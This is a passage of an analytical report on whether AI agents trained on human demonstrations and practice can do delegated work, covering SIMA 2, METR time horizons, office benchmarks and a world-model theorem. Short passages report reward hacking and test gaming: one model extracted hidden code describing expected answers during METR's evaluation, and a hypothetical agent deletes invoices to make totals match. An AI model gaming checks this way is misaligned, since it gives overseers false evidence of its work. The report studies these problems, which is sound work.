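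By then the agent succeeded often enough for feedback to be worth collecting. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022), raters watched recordings and marked the moments when a solver made progress or went wrong. From about five million marks, a network learned to estimate how well an episode was going, a quantity $U$. The agent's reward at each step was the change in that estimate:

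$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the episode up to step $t$. Picking up the requested object would raise $U$ and dropping it would lower it. An agent trained by imitation and this kind of reward together succeeded in 89% of live interactions, or 93% of the human rate. On the single task of building towers, a second round of feedback produced an agent that scored higher than people.

Training the agent first by imitation and then with feedback, as DeepMind had argued for in 2020, therefore worked. Imitation made the agent good enough to learn from feedback, and feedback then made it better than imitation alone had. But every test took place in the same kind of simulated house that the agent had trained in.

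### Demonstrations of computer use

The same method also worked for computer tasks. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) used 104 small browser tasks, such as pressing the right button, filling in a form or booking a flight on a mock website. Seventy-seven people supplied 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work. An agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning together matched the average human score, while agents trained by only one of the two did much worse.

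The flight task, which has more than 1.9 billion variations, suggests why. An agent that clicks at random will hardly ever find a reward. Demonstrations bring the agent close enough for trial and error to work, but it needs a lot of them. With a thousandth of the data, roughly six hours, imitation gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone.

Humphreys and colleagues also found that one agent trained on all 104 tasks learned each of them with less practice than an agent trained on that task alone. This is evidence of transfer, but only between tasks in the training set. The agent never scored on a task that required finding and deleting a file with typed commands, even though it had learned to type text in other tasks. Although it used a mouse and keyboard like a person, it also relied on the text of the page's underlying code, which people don't look at. Its performance fell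 by 75% without that text.

### Where imitation breaks down

An agent trained only to copy people learns what to do in the situations those people got into. An agent doing bookkeeping might type 450 into the wrong row of a spreadsheet. Skilled bookkeepers seldom make this mistake, so recordings of their work contain few examples of noticing and fixing it. The agent then has to guess its next action, and a bad guess takes it further from the situations in its training data.

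Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed this problem in 2010. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the agent errs at any one step in situations familiar from the demonstrations, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. If each error spoils only the step where it happens, the expected loss is about $\epsilon T$ steps. If an error can spoil every later step too, the loss can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$.

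For example, suppose the agent errs on one step in a thousand and never recovers. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.999^t$, and the sum of these probabilities over all steps is the expected number of spoiled steps. This is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for a task of 200 steps, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of spoiled steps. An agent that recovered at once from every error would spoil only 0.1 and 0.2 steps on average.

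The quadratic growth is a worst case. Many mistakes on a computer are easy to undo, and demonstrators who correct their own mistakes provide some of the missing examples of how to recover. To collect more of these examples deliberately, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 2011 to let the agent act, ask an expert what to do in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This works, but the expert has to stay available.

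*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes another fault, which more recordings of the same kind may not fix. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to copy the driver, and able to see the dashboard, may learn to rely on the light because it predicts braking better than anything on the road does. The network then matches the driver's actions in the recordings very well, but when it drives the car itself, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. It has learned to treat an effect of the driver's decision as the cause, and would have driven better without seeing the dashboard.

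An agent could make the same mistake in many office tasks. If bookkeepers usually send their note just after marking a spreadsheet "reconciled", the agent could learn to send the note whenever it sees that word, whether or not anyone has compared the figures.

Luan's view that agents must learn the consequences of their actions addresses this sort of failure. A recording shows what happened after a person acted, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. An agent can find out by trying the alternatives. For example, it may learn that writing "reconciled" on a spreadsheet doesn't make the totals match. This is a strong argument against relying on imitation alone, but it doesn't establish how well those lessons would transfer to other tasks.

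### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

DeepMind's later game-playing agents provide the best test of whether training on human behaviour makes an agent general, because the researchers kept some games out of the training. SIMA 1 (2024) learned from human play to follow short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in several commercial video games. Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor, *SIMA 2* (13 November 2025), called the new agent a significant step towards AGI.

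*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent made by further training a small version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The agent sees a game as a player does and produces text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. The text can also contain reasoning or a reply to the user. Most of the training data consists of recordings of people playing, paired with instructions. People don't write out their reasoning as they play, so the team had a larger Gemini model add plausible reasoning and dialogue to a small set of examples. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

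SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The human figure understates what the players could do. They knew the games but often failed because of the time limits, some as short as three seconds, and they did better without them.

The team kept two games out of training for its main test of generality. In Minecraft, the agents attempted 50 types of task. SIMA 1 managed 2 of them and SIMA 2 managed 26, at least some of the time. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. People who had never played these games succeeded on roughly 19% of a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks at their first attempts, but after two or three tasks they had learned how the game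 worked and no longer counted as beginners. The team warns against reading much into the comparison between people and the agent, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by searching in the wrong places.

SIMA 2 did generalise, but much of what it carried into new games probably came from Gemini. SIMA 1 had also learned from human play in many games, and it could do almost nothing in Minecraft. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or in emojis, although its game training was all in English. But Gemini could barely play without the game training. The small version completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games and a larger one 7.0%, despite considerable effort to write good prompts. So the model needed recordings of action to learn how to act, but it seems to have got much of its understanding of what to do from text. Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 doesn't isolate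 Gemini's effect, because the two differed in other ways too, including SIMA 2's reinforcement learning. Still, the comparison fits poorly with the idea that copying human action is what makes an agent general.

The SIMA Team also had the agent teach itself the game ASKA without any human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, another Gemini model scored the videos from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. It learned to put out a campfire, for example. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average exceeded that of people with hours of experience. These scores may be too high because they came from the same kind of model that had supplied the reward, although the team had adjusted the scoring to agree with human preferences. The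 self-taught agent also got much further into the game than the original when following a person's instructions, and built a shelter within an hour, which is more independent evidence of progress.

SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks, precise control and complicated scenes, and its memory covers only a short stretch of what it has done. DeepMind hopes to transfer its skills to robots. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called the work an interesting result but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

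### Practice in simulated workplaces

Developers of office agents have applied the same approach to ordinary software. A simulated workplace is a copy of a program, filled with invented records, where an agent can make mistakes without harming anyone. To teach an agent to reconcile invoices, engineers might generate hundreds of made-up firms, plant a known error in each firm's books, and write a program that checks the finished spreadsheet.

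The agent attempts each case several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass, for an average reward of 0.25. One common training method makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the actions in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the case. DeepMind described this difficulty in 2020, and it is a good reason to start from a model that has already learned from people.

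Amazon has its agents practise in thousands of such environments, which it calls gyms. It aims for reliability above 90%, the level at which it thinks automation becomes useful to a business. This practice addresses both faults of imitation. The agent encounters the situations its own mistakes create and can learn to recover from them. It also earns no reward for a habit that merely accompanied success in the recordings, unless the habit helps.

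But the agent learns whatever the checking program rewards. A program that compared only the totals would reward an agent for deleting an invoice to make them match. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team found a similar problem in 2022. It trained some agents with automatic rewards on six simple playroom tasks, and they did well on those tasks but scored poorly when people judged them on requests from real sessions. Training in thousands of varied environments should reduce the problem, but somebody still has to define success in advance for each one, which is the hardest part of many delegated tasks.

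### Does human data set a ceiling?

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data can reproduce many human abilities but can't by itself go beyond them, because the data doesn't contain theorems and inventions that people haven't yet discovered. An agent trained to copy the reasoning of people five thousand years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and to do better it would have to test its ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton's example of how future systems should learn is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then produced about a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

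Silver and Sutton object to much human feedback for the same reason. If people score an action before seeing its results, an agent rewarded by those scores can't discover a strategy that people underrate. The playroom researchers had also warned that an agent might avoid a step that raters usually marked as a mistake, even where it was the only way to reach the goal.

The ceiling is less firm than this suggests, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. The tower-building agent, for example, outscored people although its rewards came from human judgements. A system that only matched the best human specialist in every occupation would also easily meet the definition of AGI, so a ceiling at that level would count against hopes for superhuman AI but not for human-level AI.

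Their argument is also awkward for Method because Silver and Sutton see no reason for agents to think or act as people do, and expect them to find better ways. They do agree that greater intelligence will come from agents that act, observe the results and learn from them over long periods. AlphaProof also gets an exact reward from its proof checker, whereas the owner of a small firm who wants her books corrected can give only her opinion of the result. Experience seems likely to take agents furthest beyond people on tasks whose results can be checked objectively, and much of what people delegate can't be checked that way.

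### Does the training transfer to other kinds of work?

Method is right only if practice at some tasks improves an agent at tasks of a different kind. Gaurav Mishra, a research engineer at Amazon's AGI lab, reports that "skills learned in one environment transfer to others", but Amazon gives no figures and doesn't specify how much the environments differ. An agent that has learned to book flights on one website will probably cope with another, but reconciling invoices is a very different kind of task. Google DeepMind (2026) describes research with EVE Online, a game in which plans can take months or years and depend on what other players do. The research is part of a broader effort to build systems that learn continuously from experience, but having that goal isn't evidence that the skills transfer.

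Most measured transfer of skills is between similar tasks. After practising in computer-generated city scenes, SIMA 2 improved in most of its tests in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. But those tests, like the practice, mainly involved finding the way to something.

The SIMA Team also tested transfer between much less similar tasks, from playing games to answering exam questions. The finished agent scored 8.4% lower in coding, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science than the Gemini model it was trained from. The team regards these losses as modest, and they are by the standards of such training, since teaching a model to act can wipe out its ability to hold a conversation. But if learning to act built general intelligence, the scores should have risen, or at least held steady. They might do so in a larger model, or if the agent were trained on office work instead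 of games. To find out, a developer would have to leave whole occupations out of the training and then test the agent on them.

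## How much delegated work can agents finish today?

How much work an agent can finish depends on how long the tasks are and how reliably it has to complete them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, combines the two in a measure called the time horizon, which has become the usual way to describe progress in agents.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If a programmer needs two hours to fix a fault, it is a two-hour task even if an agent fixes it in ten minutes.

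METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified notation is

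$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $p(t)$ is the probability that the agent completes a task of length $t$.
- $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $p(h) = 1/2$.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs them so that a program can check the result and a newcomer has everything needed to start. It therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

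### The latest estimates

Horizons have grown very fast. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that summer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January 2026, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a month later. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

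An earlier press figure for Astra was much lower. In September, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) put its horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. These numbers probably belong to an older model. OpenAI had briefed reporters on Astra only a week before the article appeared, and METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. Twelve hours is also the February estimate for Opus 4.6. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February would have become about 46 hours by September, close to a working week. Huxiu also describes the figures as the time Astra can work on its own, a common misreading that METR warns against.

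All of these numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the suite and few tasks were long enough to test it. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

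The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

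When the time a task takes humans doubles, its difficulty for AI doesn't always rise by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

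Some agents also pass tasks by cheating. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

### The arithmetic of reliability

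A 50% success rate is far too low for most delegated work. No firm would keep a bookkeeper who got every second month wrong. Long tasks make high reliability difficult because small risks accumulate. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To succeed 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

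Catching mistakes makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same 99% chance of success. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in ten thousand times, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 99%. So an agent that can tell whether each step worked may complete very long tasks without being much better at any single step.

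The same reasoning predicts how the 80% horizon should compare with the 50% horizon. If an agent has a constant risk of fatal error $\lambda$ for each minute of human time, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gives the two horizons, and $\lambda$ cancels in their ratio:

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.5)} = \frac{0.223}{0.693} \approx 0.32$$

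GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should then be about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.32. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdko, which gives a ratio of 0.18. The two figures in Huxiu's article, whichever model they describe, have a ratio of only 0.10.

Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict, given how well they do at long ones. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for agents. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant risk of failure, it would have had mixed results on most of them.

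A small change to the model is enough to reproduce GPT-5's ratio. Suppose that 11% of tasks, at every length, contain something the agent simply can't do, and that a constant risk applies to the others. The agent then completes a task of length $t$ with probability $0.89\,e^{-\lambda t}$, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\ln(0.89/0.8)}{\ln(0.89/0.5)} = \frac{0.107}{0.577} \approx 0.18$$

This doesn't prove that the model is right, since METR's choice of curve also affects the ratio. METR noted in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices, and that correcting one mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But if failures do cluster in particular tasks, running the agent again won't help with a task it can't do, though people who work with it for a while can learn which tasks to do themselves.

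If an agent's 50% horizon were 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours assuming a constant risk of failure, or about 7 hours assuming GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons. A task of either length is a substantial piece of work, but an 80% success rate is far below what people expect of payroll, for example, where it would mean an error in one month out of five.

A high success rate on a single try may not be enough for a task that repeats every month. An agent that gets it right 97% of the time has only a 69% chance of completing a year without a mistake, if its errors are independent.

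### Benchmarks of office work

METR's tasks cover only a small part of what people do at computers. OSWorld covers more ordinary software. In the original 2024 version, the agent gets a virtual computer with files and programs already in place and an instruction, such as to change a setting or fill in a column. A script then checks whether the computer is in the right state. People who didn't know the tasks in advance completed about 72% of them.

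OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the current version, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra's score doesn't show that it has reached human level, because the 72% that people achieved was on a different, older set of tasks. The new tasks are probably much longer, judging by how long Astra spends on them.

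AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives more of the scores that OpenAI reported for Astra. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists among its computer-use results, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across several applications. But it solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Few people could solve even one of those problems, while many office workers spend their days moving records between programs. An agent that completes 41% of these office workflows may save less than 41% of the labour, because someone has to find the ones that went wrong.

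OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, compares agents directly with people. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a patient's care plan. The tasks took them about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%. EconoTimes (October 2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, although OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

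These impressive results cover a much wider range of work than METR's suite. But each GDPval request comes with the necessary files and clear instructions on what to produce, and the AI delivers its work only once. In a real office, a worker might spend much of the seven hours finding out what the client wants or revising a draft after a colleague has read it.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, sets a stricter standard. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

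That score is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current agents. It can still be compared with the GDPval results, which come from models of about the same age. One model did as well as professionals on GDPval nearly half the time, while the best agent on the freelance projects failed 97% of them. Freelance projects tend to be longer, and many involve images, sound or three-dimensional models. The standard differs too. A report with one weak section can still beat a human report in a comparison, but a client will probably send back an animation in which a character disappears halfway through. The choice of tasks and pass mark can therefore change the measured share of work that agents can do by a factor of almost twenty.

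### Why checkable tasks run ahead

Agents do best where a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers who study the effects of AI, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). One cause is training by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each attempt. A program can score millions of attempts at a coding problem in the time a panel of experts needs to judge a few business plans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that some results take a long time to confirm. A researcher who picks a new direction may not know for years whether it was a good choice.

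Being able to check work also helps after training. A coding agent can run its tests, see a failure and try again. In the arithmetic above, catching and retrying failed steps raised the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 99%. An agent that writes a letter to an unhappy customer has no such test. It can reread the letter, but if it misjudged the customer's mood the first time, it may well do so again.

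Checkable tasks are easier to turn into benchmarks, so published scores probably make agents look better than they would on a random sample of the work people do. METR found evidence of this in 2025, when it gave 18 real programming tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR reviewed that code by hand and found that none of it was ready to use as it stood, for example because it lacked documentation or tests of its own. Later models write much better code, but automatic tests still cover only what somebody thought to check.

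In its November 2026 update, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs but considered none of them useful enough for their own research. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few tasks of this kind to show how fast models are improving at them.

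Because of this gap, a trend in coding is a poor guide to when an agent will be able to run a marketing campaign. But the gap doesn't show that agents are incapable of open-ended work in principle. People learn to do such work from scarce and late feedback, and developers can train models on expert opinions.

### Agents at work

Agents score lower in tests on real work in real organisations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

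OpenAI and Google have published data on how well agents do the work their own staff assign to them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses this data to calculate time horizons, meaning the length of task that agents can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the time horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

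Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. The gap is probably real, since OpenAI also says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. But its size is doubtful, because Naam compared the companies' data with extrapolations from a general capability index, not with horizons METR had measured. The task lengths may not be comparable either, because an employee who knows the project might need 20 minutes for a task that would take METR's newcomers two hours.

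Naam discusses the objection that nobody could fulfil some of the requests. In the model with a fixed share of hopeless tasks, raising that share from 11% to 19% cuts the 80% horizon from 18% of the 50% horizon to less than 3%. Above 20%, no agent can reach 80% success, so there is no 80% horizon. A minority of unclear or impossible requests could therefore account for much of the difference. That would only partly defend the agents, because part of an employee's job is to notice that a request makes no sense and go back to whoever made it.

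METR wrote in January 2026 that its tasks are all self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a time horizon of three years could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone.

A few companies have tested agents by having them run a whole business. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over a messaging system, while people did the physical work. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online,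 the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The model already had the skills to avoid these mistakes, since it could easily have calculated the profit on each sale.

Agents have improved greatly since then, but a more ambitious trial in 2026 ran into some of the same problems. An AI ran a shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so the AI's mistakes are more informative than the loss. It reportedly fell behind on the rent and approved requests for leave without considering whether it should. A current agent would very probably pass a benchmark task such as "pay this month's rent". In the shop, the AI had to remember the rent without being asked and weigh it against everything else that needed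 money that month, and people bore the loss when it failed.

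## Would an agent that could carry out any instruction have to be generally intelligent?

No agent at the end of 2026 completes everything people ask of it, so nobody can test Sufficiency by examining one that does. The claim has to rest on an argument about what such an agent would need:

1. Instructions in ordinary language can ask for anything a person can do at a computer.
2. Carrying out all of those instructions takes every ability that belongs to general intelligence.
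3. So an agent that could carry them all out would be generally intelligent.

If the argument works, delegated tasks are AGI-complete, meaning that nobody can build a machine that handles them fully without giving it general intelligence.

Possible instructions vary widely. The owner who wanted her invoices reconciled could also ask the agent to learn the tax rules of a country the firm has never sold to, or to work out why a loyal customer has stopped ordering. For almost any mental ability, it's easy to think of an instruction that seems to need it. But the argument fails if a machine can carry out the instruction without that ability.

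"Any instruction" also needs a limit. "Tell me whether this program will ever stop running" is a clear request, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues from this result that no machine could ever qualify as a "universal problem solver" if the tasks include such requests. If the tasks are restricted to ones a machine could manage, the machine is only competent within a bounded domain. The paper is right that generality is relative to a set of tasks, but it goes too far in saying that a claim of generality over a restricted set is empty. A machine that could do whatever a competent person could do in a week with a computer would be remarkable, even though that set of tasks is bounded.

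### From AI-complete to AGI-complete

The word "complete" comes from the theory of computation. One problem reduces to another if a fast method for the second would also give a fast method for the first. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Many puzzles about timetables, routes and circuits are complete for a class called NP, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others.

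By 1987, AI researchers were using "AI-complete" to describe problems that seemed to need all of human intelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) defines the term more formally and applies it to the Turing test. An interrogator can put any other AI problem to the machine as a question, so all those problems reduce to passing the test. Carrying out any instruction is AI-complete in the same way, because a user can give an agent any problem as an instruction.

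This reduction is too easy to be informative. NP-completeness results are surprising because a timetabling problem doesn't look as though it could encode a logic circuit. "Carry out any instruction" obviously includes every problem that can be written as an instruction, so calling it complete adds little to the premise that anything can be requested. The class of problems that need general intelligence also lacks the exact definition that NP has.

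A claim that some narrower problem is AI-complete would be more informative, but such claims have fared badly. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) gives the example of human-level image recognition, which was called AI-complete until machines outperformed people at it without being generally intelligent. People use a broad understanding of the world to recognise what is in a picture, so it was natural to infer that machines would have to as well. Anyone who thinks office work is AGI-complete because people use general intelligence to do it may be repeating the mistake. A defender could reply that machines had only learned to label photographs, and that understanding everything in a picture is much harder. Image recognition would then still count as AI-complete, but only because the task had been broadened until it again included nearly everything.

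Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggests that language itself is AGI-complete, according to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A language model starts by learning one narrow task, predicting the next word, but doing this well for all kinds of text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Predicting the total at the bottom of an invoice, for example, takes arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

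Agüera y Arcas claims that mastering language brings other abilities with it. Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in people, who can lose it through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. These cases show that the other abilities can survive without language, but not that someone can master language without them. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are a better counterexample, since many speak fluently but have great difficulty with numbers and spatial tasks. Agüera y Arcas could reply that this is weak evidence about language models, because they have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

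Evidence from machines is mixed. In SIMA 2, language seems to have given the agent much of what it needed, but not the ability to act. In Musser's article, the AI researcher Joscha Bach argues that today's models are not general at all, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text.

### A theorem about world models

The claim that an agent able to carry out any instruction would have to be generally intelligent has better support from a theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Google DeepMind's Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

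In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite number of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. A world model is an approximation $\hat{P}$ of all these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is:

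- $n$ is the goal depth, the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle.
- $\delta$ is the failure rate, which measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any agent could have. If the best agent would succeed 40% of the time and $\delta = 0.1$, this agent succeeds at least 36% of the time.

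For any $n$ above 1, an observer who can give the agent goals and watch what it chooses can work out each probability with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action works half the time, so $P = 0.5$, and $\delta = 0.1$. The error is then at most about 0.24 for a goal depth of 11, 0.075 for 101 and 0.024 for 1,001. An agent that can handle only 11 sub-goals might behave as if the probability were anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74, which is too wide a range to be much of a model. At a depth of 1,001, the estimate has to lie between about 0.48 and 0.52. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success ($\delta = 0.9$) would have an error of at most about 0.07 at a depth of 1,001.

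The proof uses either-or goals, in which the agent has to commit before it sees what happens. Suppose that uploading a file to a bank's website works 70% of the time, and a user gives the agent this instruction: "Either click the red button, then try the upload ten times and succeed at most $k$ times, or click the blue button, then try it ten times and succeed more than $k$ times." The agent can't change how often the upload works, so its only decision is which button to click. If $k$ is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so blue is the better choice. If $k$ is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so red is better. The observer repeats the instruction with larger and larger values of $k$, sees the agent switch from blue to red at 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10.

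An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent may pick a button with as little as half the better button's chance of success, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. More attempts make the estimate more precise, but they also make the goal deeper, because each attempt adds two sub-goals: trying the upload and getting a particular result. Ten attempts plus the first click give a depth of 21.

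Sufficiency is about an agent that could carry out any instruction, including peculiar ones like this that no employer would give. The theorem also applies regardless of what the agent is made of or how its developers trained it, because the observer never looks inside the agent.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals are all one step away. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If one upload button works 70% of the time and another 40%, the best agent clicks the first. It would make the same choice if the figures were 7% and 4%, so its choice doesn't reveal them. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all immediate goals even though its behaviour doesn't narrow down any of the probabilities.

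This is a reason to think long delegated tasks are better evidence of intelligence than single replies. But METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, which isn't the same as goal depth. A week-long task might have few dependent steps, and a script can complete a thousand sub-goals in a row if it never has to choose between them under uncertainty.

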